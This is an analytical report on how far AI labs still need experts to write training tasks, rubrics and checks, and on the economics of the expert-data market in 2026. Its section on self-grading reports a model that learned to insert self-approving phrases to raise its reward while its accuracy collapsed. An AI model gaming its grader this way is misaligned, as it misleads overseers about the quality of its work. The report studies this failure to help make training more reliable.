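The top row comes from a single run on a different subject, so it can't be compared directly with the others. Muse Spark also judged whether the benchmarks were sound, and may have missed faults that made them look hard. A more controlled comparison gave a similar result. When a run on another benchmark had stalled, Li and colleagues split the run into two branches and gave one of them three instructions, such as to set the solver a job lasting several hours. Muse Spark's final score was 64.2 on the benchmark made with the instructions and 88.1 on the one made without them. The people in these experiments wrote a plan or a few comments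 and the model wrote all the tasks, which took people far less work than writing the tasks themselves. Li and colleagues expect stronger models to need less of this help.

### Proof checkers and OpenAI's 4,000 problems

Mathematics has the most reliable way to check a model's work. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its kernel, a small program, tests every step against the rules of logic, so a persuasive but wrong proof fails. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives the library Mathlib as the main reason to use Lean, because it already contains a large body of checked mathematics.

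A proof checker lets a model produce its own training data. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early system that searched for Lean proofs of high-school competition problems. OpenAI added each new proof to the training data, and the retrained model could then prove harder statements.

By October 2026 the problems had moved beyond school exercises. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers with results on 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech and colleagues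 very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000.

Nobody had to show the model a solution, since most of these problems had none. But mathematicians had posed the problems in their own research and agreed on the definitions. Someone also has to confirm that a Lean statement means the same as the original problem. Lean can't do this, because it only checks whether a proof establishes the statement as written. If 3 and 5 are natural numbers in Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a careless translation can state a different problem from the one intended.

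This checking was incomplete when OpenAI published. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code and nobody had yet tested it systematically. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena adds that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

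When the code does state the main theorem, people have much less to check. One of the papers takes 199 pages to show that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a certain region. Leech and colleagues point out that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. A mathematician who trusts Lean can therefore read those lines instead of the whole paper. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code.

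In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists in formalizing mathematics agree that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems. They would welcome a coordinated effort to put all of mathematics into Lean, but warn that rushing it would probably do lasting damage.

### Checking the right things

Even a perfect checker is of little use to a model that checks the wrong things, as happened with the emulators in Mechanize's GBA Eval. A Game Boy Advance is deterministic, so the same game and button presses always produce the same sequence of pictures. A model could therefore have checked any gameplay it chose against the perfect emulator.

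Most models wrote tests that pressed no buttons, according to Yang, the Mechanize engineer who worked on the evaluation. Tests from the more sophisticated models, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, sometimes pressed A to get past the start menu but went no further.

Erdil thinks models do best when they can copy a precaution that people have already worked out, and do badly when a new system can fail in new ways. He gives the example of a user who accidentally pastes a huge document into a password box and freezes the website. A programmer can easily test for this, but only after thinking of it or hearing about it from a user.

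Mechanize has an interest in such failures because it sells tasks that could train models to avoid them, and both models Yang names now have stronger successors. The failure also looks easy to fix. Someone could record a few hours of play, or a program could press buttons at random, and the results could be checked automatically against the perfect emulator. The example is therefore good evidence that models neglected how people would use their software, but weaker evidence that experts must write tests in bulk. Most office work is harder to check because there is no perfect version to compare it with.

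### Rubrics with and without an expert's answer

A developer who wants to do without experts for open-ended work needs a model that can write rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, which sells expert data, compared several sources of rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In their method, a strong model reads a question, usually with a reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria, labeling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, then writes 16 answers to the question, GPT-4o-mini grades them, and GRPO updates the smaller model.

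The grader can check the criteria one by one and add up the weights, or it can read the whole rubric and give a single mark out of ten. The single mark worked better overall. General criteria applied to every question, such as "response is concise", worked worse because they didn't cover what mattered in each case.

The main experiments used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions with model-written rubrics. Compared with training on a grader's marks without a rubric, the method gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science.

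In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics written by models with rubrics written by physicians. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians had written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the model trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, as demonstrations | 20.4% |
| Marks out of ten, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
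| Marks out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

When the model writing the rubrics could see a reference answer, its rubrics worked about as well as the physicians', even though the test favoured the physicians by using rubrics from the same collection as theirs. An expert who has written or approved one good answer may therefore not need to write a rubric as well.

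Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial because the score was lower without reference answers. This conclusion suits their employer, and their figures support only a weaker version of it. Physicians' rubrics raised the score by 10.9 points over plain marks out of ten, while model-written rubrics raised it by 8.1 points, about three-quarters as much, with no expert material. In another comparison, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers scored 34.2%, 0.6 points below the physicians' rubrics. Differences this small mean little, since two apparently similar runs with reference answers scored 35.9% and 37.2%.

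Models seem to be worse at writing criteria for faults. When Gunjal and colleagues left out all the pitfall criteria, the score didn't change. They suggest that anticipating a model's mistakes takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. If so, experts could help most by supplying the penalties. Rubrics with too few penalties encourage padding. But the models that wrote the rubrics in this study are old by now, and nobody has repeated the comparison with the strongest models of late 2026.

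### Rubrics from research

A model that writes a rubric from memory can only use what it already knows. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has the model look for sources first. Over several rounds of searching, the model collects facts, requirements and common mistakes, and turns them into short criteria that a grader can mark yes or no. For the liability memo, it might find court decisions on gross negligence and write a criterion requiring the answer to apply the test they set out.

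They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rubrics from several sources and tested it on six benchmarks of research and expert reasoning.

| Source of the rubrics | Average of the six scores |
|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 58.6 |
| Supplied with existing benchmarks | 60.0 |
| Research by GPT-5 | 60.5 |
| Research by Gemini | 61.6 |
| Research by the model itself, after three rounds | 61.2 |

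The differences between sources are small. Mei and colleagues call the existing rubrics expert-authored, but models wrote two of the four collections they list, the medical and scientific sets from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The experiment therefore can't show that rubrics based on a model's research are better than those written by experts. It does show that a fairly small model can write rubrics for its own training that are about as useful as those from much stronger models.

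This works only for a few rounds. When Mei and colleagues deliberately continued with a 30-billion-parameter model, its average score on the research benchmarks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth. In each round, the rubrics came from a model that the previous rubrics had already distorted.

Before the collapse, the share of attempts with a zero or nearly perfect score jumped from 5% in the second round to 20% in the third, a warning sign that a program can measure without an expert. People still supplied the questions and the benchmarks that revealed the decline, and they wrote most of the sources the model searched.

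### Models that grade themselves

In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) kept the physicians' rubrics and replaced only the grader. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of the easier HealthBench conversations, using the model's grades of its own answers as the reward. Its score on the hard subset, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 14.7% to 50.0%. When a fixed copy of the original model did the grading during training, the score reached 44.6%.

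Before training, Qwen3-32B graded its own answers leniently, scoring them 28.8% where GPT-4.1 scored them 14.7%. This apparently did little harm, perhaps because GRPO only compares attempts at the same task, so scores that are all inflated cancel out. However, the model's answers did become longer and less clear.

Physicians had still written every criterion. When Ye and colleagues used 4,000 machine-made conversations and rubrics instead, the model improved less. Training it to copy the physicians' preferred answers worked much worse, cutting its score on the hard subset from about 20% to almost zero in a mode without written reasoning. In this experiment, the physicians' criteria were far more useful than their answers were as examples to imitate.

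*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) also did without rubrics. A small model solved school mathematics problems and was then asked about its own solution, "Is the answer correct?" The higher the probability it assigned to "Yes", the higher the reward. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the known correct answers.

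With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models didn't prevent this, because the trained model found phrases that most of them accepted. Showing the grader the true answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented it.

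If the same proportion worked for legal memos, a lawyer would need to supply answers for one task in a hundred. But school mathematics is a favourable case, because each problem has a single answer and a grader who is given it has almost nothing left to judge. Even with a lawyer's reference memo, a grader would have much more to judge.

### Rubrics learned from expert writing

Experts have also published a lot of good work, which developers can learn from without hiring anyone. Li and colleagues tried this with academic papers. They removed one section from each paper, had a model write a replacement, and asked models which version was better. The models chose the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote it and which one judged. When the judges used ordinary model-written rubrics, they scored the replacement higher every time.

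Li and colleagues' method, RL-XAR, assumes that the expert's version is better. One model writes rubrics from a set of instructions, and another revises the instructions so that the rubrics score the expert's version higher. This took only 13 papers, including five held back as a check. On those five, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the experts' sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's. The original rubrics had mostly listed content to cover, which rewarded attempts to summarise the whole paper. The revised ones gave credit for selecting what belonged in the section.

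They then used the learned rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B. On a scale where the human originals score 10, its score rose from 8.1 to 9.6 on paper sections, from 2.8 to 8.2 on stories and from 2.7 to 4.0 on Wikipedia articles. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred its writing to what the model wrote before this training for 16 of 18 paper sections and 19 of 20 stories. These results are encouraging, but the comparisons were small and the researchers were judging their own method.

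The rubrics also needed renewing. Training on the first set of rubrics for papers reduced the model's score on the second set from 10.4 to 7.0, and the score recovered only after the model trained on both. In the stories, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals, yet the rubric score rose. A simple program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation brought the average down to 20 words without lowering the rubric score.

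Experts wrote the texts used in this experiment, though none of the criteria, and other people had already picked out many of the good texts by awarding literary prizes or marking the best Wikipedia articles. This selection matters, since in Li and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5.6 with human authors, the best human papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6 on the learned rubrics, and the weakest only 0.37 points higher.

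The method therefore suits kinds of writing with plenty of published work that is better than what models produce, such as novels and scientific papers. It mostly doesn't suit legal memos, because firms keep them confidential. A memo can also resemble expert writing and still be wrong. From published writing, a model could learn to write as concisely and organize a memo as well as a good lawyer, yet still mistake the fees invoiced for the fees paid.

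### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Li and colleagues likewise describe AI as superhuman at some verifiable tasks but still relatively weak at tasks such as writing well.

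The experiments with self-made data suggest one cause of the gap between work that can be checked automatically and work that needs judgment. With a proof checker or a good set of tests, a laboratory can keep using compute to generate correct solutions and train on them. When a model is the judge, the same process works for a while, but then the scores become a less accurate measure of the work's quality. The gap may not be growing everywhere, however. Models have also improved quickly at freelance projects, and there is no common scale for comparing progress on proofs with progress on memos.

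### The human work that remains

In mathematics and much of programming, models no longer need people to show them solutions. They can also produce many of the tasks if people have already written open problems, working code or tests. In open-ended work, experts can often replace thousands of criteria with something smaller, such as one approved answer per task or a collection of published work. Foody's third premise is too strong if it means that people must write most of the missing measures.

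Other work has moved to a later stage, where people now choose what is worth testing, check that a formal statement or a rubric means what they intended, and look for faults in high-scoring results. Finding those faults is the hardest job to hand over to AI, because a model with the same blind spots as the grader will miss the faults the grader missed.

An experiment could show whether experts are still needed to write and check the tasks. A laboratory would train two copies of a frontier model in a field without an answer key, such as contract law, using the same amount of compute. Experts would write and check the tasks for the first copy. Models would write the tasks and rubrics and do all the checking for the second. This would continue well past the four or five rounds in which Mei and colleagues' model collapsed. Lawyers who had worked on neither copy would then judge memos from both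 without knowing which copy wrote them.

If the second copy performed as well as the first, the laboratory could produce training data without experts writing it. To stop using experts to check the data too, it would need evidence that the models' checks catch the faults lawyers would catch. Suppose lawyers reviewed 300 memos chosen at random from those the models had approved, and found no serious faults. The laboratory could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of approved memos had such a fault. The result would also have to hold in several fields and for later models. Otherwise, experts would have to check the data again for each new field or model.

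## What the demand for expert data depends on

A laboratory doesn't want contract-law tasks for their own sake, any more than a car maker wants steel. It wants a model that law firms will pay for. Economists call this derived demand, because what a buyer will pay for an input depends on what the finished product earns. Another batch of tasks is worth buying as long as

value of the ability it adds > price of the batch + compute to train on it + cost of checking it

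The left side is much harder to estimate than the right. It depends on what customers pay for the work and on whether the model would have learned the ability from another source.

### The value of the work

Wages give a rough idea of what an ability is worth. Suppose a model does 2% of the work in an occupation, and the laboratory collects a tenth of the wages that employers save. If the occupation's total wage bill is $50 billion, the laboratory earns $100 million a year. If the wage bill is $500 million, it earns $1 million. If a thousand tasks at $1,000 each were enough in both cases, the laboratory would recover the $1 million it spent in about four days in the large occupation and in a year in the small one.

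Laboratories seem to choose fields in roughly this way. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the data industry by the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as working through fields in order of economic value, including finance, law, cybersecurity and science. Data for well-paid work also costs more, because suppliers base their quotes on what the expert normally earns and how long the task takes. But a lawyer's hour might cost only five times as much as a clerk's, while the wage bills in the example differ by a factor of 100.

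### Work that no benchmark covers

Foody's second premise was that little of the valuable work people do has a measure. His company, Mercor, tried to count how much does in *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026. The map uses O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. This report calls those tasks "duties" to distinguish them from the tasks that models attempt.

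Mercor chose 29 benchmarks and used a language model to match each benchmark prompt to the duties it resembled. A duty counts as covered if at least five prompts match it. The benchmarks cover 924 duties, or 4.9%, in 208 occupations. Mercor combined this result with another research group's estimates of how long workers spend on each duty, which also came from a language model, and concluded that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on duties with little or no coverage.

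| Job family | Occupations with a covered duty | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Within a field, the benchmarks also cover better-paid jobs more thoroughly. They include many of the lawyers' duties that AI could plausibly help with, but very few of the duties of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI.

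Mercor calls the results provisional. An incomplete list of benchmarks understates coverage, and the company says it can't easily tell how large the error could be. It also left out benchmarks that models have saturated and capped the number per job family, which hides some of the coverage of software work. Still, the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Even if a complete list covered three times as many hours, 70% of hours would remain uncovered.

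The 90% is a poor guide to demand for other reasons. It includes hours of physical work, such as lifting patients or driving lorries, which written tasks can't teach a language model to do. If half of all hours were physical work without any coverage, benchmarks would cover about 20% of the rest. On the other hand, a duty counts as covered with only five prompts. One of the lawyers' duties is to draft and review documents "such as wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases, and contracts", and five prompts about leases alone would cover it. The map also leaves out the private evaluation sets and training tasks that laboratories already own, apart from Mercor's own benchmarks.

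Mercor sells the work that would fill the gaps, so it benefits if they look large. According to 硅星人, it has also estimated that suppliers have so far produced only 2% to 5% of the data frontier laboratories need, but this figure can't be checked without knowing what "need" means. The nearest comparison from a buyer is OpenAI's count for GDPval, whose published tasks cover 208 of 1,470 specific duties, or 14%. The two counts use different lists and methods, but most duties are uncovered in both.

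A job duty that existing tasks don't cover creates demand for expert data only if models trained on other work still do it badly. For example, a model may learn enough from lawyers' tasks to do a court clerk's work without any tasks written for clerks.

### Transfer and the cost of covering the economy

Suppose each of the 18,797 duties needed its own 1,000 training tasks, about as many as Surge AI used in each of its experiments, at $1,000 apiece:

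18,797 × 1,000 × $1,000 ≈ $19 billion

One projection put OpenAI's 2026 spending on research and development compute at roughly that amount. If each training task served ten duties, the cost would be $1.9 billion, which a large laboratory with a data budget of $1 billion a year could pay in about two years.

| Price per training task | Each serves 1 duty | Each serves 10 duties | Each serves 100 duties |
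|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $3.8 billion | $380 million | $38 million |
| $1,000 | $18.8 billion | $1.9 billion | $190 million |
| $2,000 | $37.6 billion | $3.8 billion | $380 million |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, since many duties are physical, some need no training, and tasks become less useful over time. They do show that the most important unknown is how many duties one task serves. Buyers know the price of a typical task to within a factor of ten, but nobody outside the laboratories can say whether a task serves one duty or a hundred.

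A laboratory could measure transfer as an exchange rate between tasks for different duties. If 1,000 banking tasks improved a model's insurance work as much as 100 insurance tasks would, each banking task would be worth a tenth of an insurance task. If a banking task had its full value for its own duty and a tenth of that value for each of 90 others, it would serve the equivalent of 1 + 90 × 0.1 = 10 duties.

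More transfer doesn't necessarily mean less spending, because it also makes each task more valuable. Suppose a laboratory would pay $1 million or more for ability at only 500 duties, but at least $100,000 for 10,000 of them and at least $10,000 for all of them. With tasks at $1,000 each and 1,000 tasks per duty, it would spend:

| Duties served by each task | Cost of covering one duty | Duties worth covering | Total spending |
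|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 500 | $500 million |
| 10 | $100,000 | 10,000 | $1 billion |
| 100 | $10,000 | 18,797 | $188 million |

Moderate transfer doubles spending here, because it makes thousands of less valuable duties worth the cost. Only very wide transfer reduces spending. Sellers of expert data can therefore welcome results that show gains on neighbouring kinds of work, even though these results weaken Foody's fourth premise, that skill doesn't spread far to work nobody has measured.

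The measured results so far, such as those from Surge's two experiments, are of that kind. Mercor has published a similar training result, which EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises. Specialists prepared 1,928 tasks, Mercor trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B on them, and the model's pass rate on a separate benchmark of 480 tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. A gain on one benchmark can't show how far a skill spreads. Measuring that requires testing the trained model on occupations that none of its training tasks came from, and comparing its gain with the gain from training on tasks from those occupations.

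One founder who builds environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. A researcher wanted tasks that resemble each other and draw on common skills, which makes sense only if training on one task helps a model with others.

Laboratories' planning suggests something in between. A researcher told 硅星人 about a team that divides its model into more than twenty basic abilities and 80 to 90 fields of use. The team draws these as a tree, adds data one branch at a time, and checks which abilities have improved. Another training team said that 10,000 to 100,000 good items can make a model quite capable in some fields. If 85 fields each needed that many, at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan an item (the price the outlet reports for records of user behaviour), the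 data would cost between about $125 million and $3.8 billion. The whole range is below $19 billion because 85 fields are far fewer than 18,797 duties.

The same report describes laboratories training separate versions of a model for different fields and then combining them. DeepSeek, for instance, distils several specialised models into one. Laboratories would have less reason to train specialists if skill in one field transferred freely to all the others. But combining versions also makes it easy to buy data for one weakness at a time, so laboratories might work this way even if transfer were fairly strong. A few thousand examples that target the weakness may be cheaper than waiting for a general improvement.

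There is reasonable evidence that models transfer skills between similar kinds of work, but very little on whether they do so between distant kinds, such as from banking to logistics. The cost of collecting expert data for the whole economy depends mostly on transfer between distant kinds of work.

### Patel's dilemma

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, treats the purchases as evidence about how models learn. A supply chain of companies builds environments in which models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, this training is pointless, and if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) "is not imminent".

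He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the billions now going to experts with the expert systems of an earlier era. Programmers built those systems by turning specialists' reasoning into explicit rules, whereas specialists now supply examples of their reasoning for a model to imitate. Millidge concluded that a system that needs so much prepared material still lacks the core of learning, and he moved his forecast for AGI slightly later.

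One objection Patel answers is that laboratories need this practice only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn like people. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make consultants' slides, so laboratories that do this must expect their models to generalise poorly. This second point is weaker, because a laboratory might train models to make slides because consultants will pay for those models, and spend the income on research.

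The other objection is that teaching a skill once, during training, is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on skills that are specific to one company and vary from person to person and day to day.

A reader's reply to the essay makes two more arguments against the dilemma. The first is that enough varied practice might teach models to handle unfamiliar situations in general, much as reading the internet gave them common sense. An agent could then start a new job, take notes and improve without any change to its parameters, and the purchases would have helped models learn on the job. The second considers thousands of agents together. They might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person, but they could notice which skills they lacked,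 build environments for them and share what they learned. This wouldn't work for everything, since some experiences, such as fighting a war, can't be repeated thousands of times for practice. Experts would also have little part in it if the agents built the environments themselves.

A simpler problem with inferring laboratories' beliefs from their purchases is that data can pay for itself quickly. If a batch of office tasks costs $10 million and brings in an extra $2 million of profit a month, it pays for itself in five months. A laboratory should therefore buy it even if it expects models to learn on the job in two years. The purchase would show only that the laboratory doesn't expect models to learn on the job within a few months.

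The dilemma is more useful for predicting demand for expert data than for forecasting AGI. If models learned well on the job, laboratories would have much less reason to buy training tasks for common office work. Demand for testing would fall less, because employers would still want to check that a model had learned the right thing, and part of the experts' work would shift to correcting models on the job. Patel expects early versions of this kind of learning in 2026, and expects models to take another five to ten years to match people at it. On that schedule, demand for training tasks would shrink slowly, and some kinds would disappear years before others.

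### Wear, compute and substitutes

A laboratory's spending depends as much on how often it must replace its tasks as on how many it needs. If it wants to keep 100,000 useful tasks in stock and half of them become too easy for its models each year, it has to replace 50,000 a year, which costs $50 million at $1,000 each. Suppliers therefore face pressure to offer new material. According to 硅星人, a laboratory may buy 100,000 items and rework them into 300,000, after which the supplier can hardly sell it the same material again. For example, a supplier that has already delivered tasks in one branch of law has to offer another branch.

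More computing power for reinforcement learning should also increase demand for expert data, since the two are complements. Kourabi and Patel attribute 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models to post-training with increasing amounts of compute. Each increase makes poor tasks more expensive to run. But returns to this compute may be low. Dwarkesh Patel cites an estimate by Toby Ord, based on the early o-series models, that reinforcement learning would need about a million times as much compute to produce a gain similar to that between one GPT generation and the next. If that were still true, laboratories would have a strong reason to look for better tasks, but also a reason to move money back to pretraining, which would reduce demand for such tasks.

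In China, a shortage of chips seems to have increased spending on data, though it would be expected to reduce it if the two were complements. A purchasing manager who works with leading laboratories told Huxiu that large companies had approved huge budgets for both compute and data at the start of the year. They couldn't easily buy advanced chips, so they spent their data budgets, reasoning that more data was unlikely to make the results worse.

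China also provides the clearest example of a substitute for expert data. Huxiu reports that for two years, many Chinese teams trained their models on the output of stronger ones, which was cheap and got them to 80% or 90% of frontier performance. Then foreign companies restricted access to their models, and teams found that they could not surpass the models they were copying through imitation alone. Demand for expert data rose sharply. Several other things changed at the same time, but this sequence is what one would expect if model output had been replacing expert work.

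Records of real work are another substitute when they are available. Barber and Denain note that companies such as Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can turn their users' activity into training tasks. One Chinese supplier, Humanlaya, looks for the emails and business records of bankrupt companies that had about 100 employees at their peak. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* explains that most companies still in business refuse to share such material, so laboratories pay those companies' current and former employees to recreate it. Mercor was also looking for start-up founders who could authorise access to a large codebase, and said a few had agreed. Laboratories still need experts, because the records rarely include the reasons for an employee's actions.

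### Laboratories that build their own

When a laboratory hires its own experts, suppliers lose a sale, but the demand for expert work stays the same. According to *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a profile of Mercor, the laboratory's researchers usually stay closely involved in training goals, important evaluations and data standards, while outside suppliers recruit the experts, check their qualifications and manage production.

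Suppliers mainly offer speed and flexibility. A laboratory can ask for several thousand people at short notice and end the project when its needs change. An employer would find it much harder to dismiss permanent staff or lower their pay this quickly. Forbes interviewed contractors who had worked on a Mercor project for Meta. The project's group chat had more than 5,000 members before the work suddenly stopped. Some contractors had earned $21 an hour and then received an offer of $16 on another project. Mercor disputed the reporting and said it had told people that the project was temporary.

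Chinese laboratories differ widely in how much training data they buy. Lambert (2026) toured Beijing's laboratories in spring 2026 and found that they tended to build their data rather than buy it (*Notes from inside China's AI labs*). The notes in *The data industry is still immature* attribute this to the poor quality of what suppliers offer, and add that researchers spend a lot of time making environments by hand. 硅星人 reports that nine in ten of DeepSeek's researchers work on data, though the company also has a dedicated buyer. Kimi's developer rarely buys from outside, while ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all bought more in 2026.

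Making data in-house depends on having staff who want to do it. Huxiu's sources say that language-model teams at some large Chinese companies promote people for papers and new architectures, so the best researchers avoid data work and the companies buy data instead. By contrast, senior staff on ByteDance's video-generation team prepared the data themselves, and insiders say their standards were better than almost any competitor's. Some companies also use suppliers to distance themselves from data with doubtful copyright or privacy status. In such cases, spending on suppliers can rise even if the need for expert work doesn't.

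### Prices and the number of buyers

Most of the task prices interviewees quoted to Barber and Denain were between $200 and $2,000, though a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. The environment costs extra, from about $20,000 for a copy of a simple website to around $300,000 for a convincing copy of a product such as Slack. Chinese prices are similar. A record of every step and tool in someone's workflow costs up to about 10,000 yuan, or just under $1,500.

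Pay rates show roughly how much work these prices buy. Mercor advertised for lawyers fluent in Chinese and English at $70 to $80 an hour, and about two-thirds of its revenue goes to contractors, so an hour of such a lawyer's time costs the buyer around $112. At that rate, $200 buys less than two hours and $2,000 buys about 18. The liability memo in the invented example took 36.6 hours of drafting and checking per usable task, which would cost about $4,100. Most tasks that laboratories buy must therefore be simpler, involve less checking, or come from people who earn less.

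The price a laboratory pays may also be a poor guide to what the expert receives. In one Chinese order that Huxiu describes, a laboratory paid 50 yuan for each of 100,000 legal, medical and programming answers. The first contractor passed the work on at 30 yuan, the second at 12 to 15, and students did it for 1.5 to 3 yuan. Buyers usually check 3% to 5% of such an order, so the contractors took care over the first 5% and used scripts to fill in the rest.

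Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive tasks cost four to five times as much as tasks the seller can also sell to others. This is roughly what one would expect if the seller could otherwise find four or five customers. More buyers therefore raise the price of exclusivity but lower the price each pays for a shared task, because the same expert hours serve several orders. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 硅星人 that the company sells both exclusive and shared data.

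Exclusive data is worth paying extra for only while it stays secret. In spring 2026 attackers broke into Mercor's systems, and Meta suspended its work with the company. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that such breaches could soon erase the advantage American laboratories get from specialised data. A laboratory that expects its tasks to leak should prefer cheaper, non-exclusive data.

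An evaluation task can reasonably cost more than a training task, because the laboratory uses it more and has more to lose if it is faulty or a rival trains on it. For example, a $1,000 training task that a model attempts 64 times on each of five occasions would cost about $3 per attempt. A $10,000 evaluation task run 24 times on each of 100 versions of a model would cost about $4 per attempt. The higher price is also consistent with the premium for exclusivity, which would raise the price of a $2,000 task to between $8,000 and $10,000. However, laboratories need far fewer evaluation tasks. An employee of one start-up estimated that requests for training environments outnumber those for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one.

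### The market in 2026

The best figures for any seller come from financial documents that The Information saw. Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, presents the 70% as growth over the same period a year earlier, which makes Mercor's growth look much slower than it was.

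| Period | Mercor's revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $361 million | calculated from the 70% increase |
| First half of 2026 | $614 million | company documents |
| June 2026, as an annual rate | $2 billion | company documents and a post by Foody |
| End of 2026, as an annual rate | $2.8 billion | company forecast |
| 2030 | nearly $69 billion | company forecast |

Gross revenue includes the money that goes to contractors. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, so it kept at most around $200 million of the $614 million. Mercor's announcement that it was paying contractors over $14 million a week in May is consistent with these documents. At that rate, contractors would have received about $364 million in half a year, compared with roughly $410 million if they got two-thirds of revenue.

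Rivals are growing too, though their figures are less complete. Surge AI's revenue was about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a Forbes interview with its founder. 硅谷101's overview of the industry, *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (2026), reports that investors valued AfterQuery at $300 million in April 2026 and $3.2 billion in September. These valuations reflect investors' expectations, so they don't show how much laboratories have bought.

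The most common estimate of what buyers spend is $1 billion a year for each leading laboratory. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) gave this figure in September 2025, and *本周AI项目推荐* (黄, 2026) attributed nearly the same estimate for several laboratories to Handshake, which sells data. It agrees with AfterQuery's figure for OpenAI, but these estimates may not be independent. The round number is probably out of date, because it has stayed the same for a year while Mercor's revenue has more than tripled.

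Estimates of China's spending on data conflict. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. EconoTimes attributes this figure to two entrepreneurs, who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Huxiu puts China's core budget for advanced data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or under $300 million. Forbes's figure covers all kinds of labelling, which might explain the difference, but neither figure is reliable enough to support precise conclusions.

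American sellers want this business. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese customers. Politics could close the market again. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, which compete with Mercor, have criticised its Chinese sales. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

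### Companies that want their own evaluations

Mercor expects model makers to account for a smaller share of its revenue. According to 周, it forecasts that in 2030 Fortune 2000 companies will supply 57% of revenue and model makers less than a third. Sales to model makers could still reach $23 billion that year, about twelve times their annual rate in June 2026.

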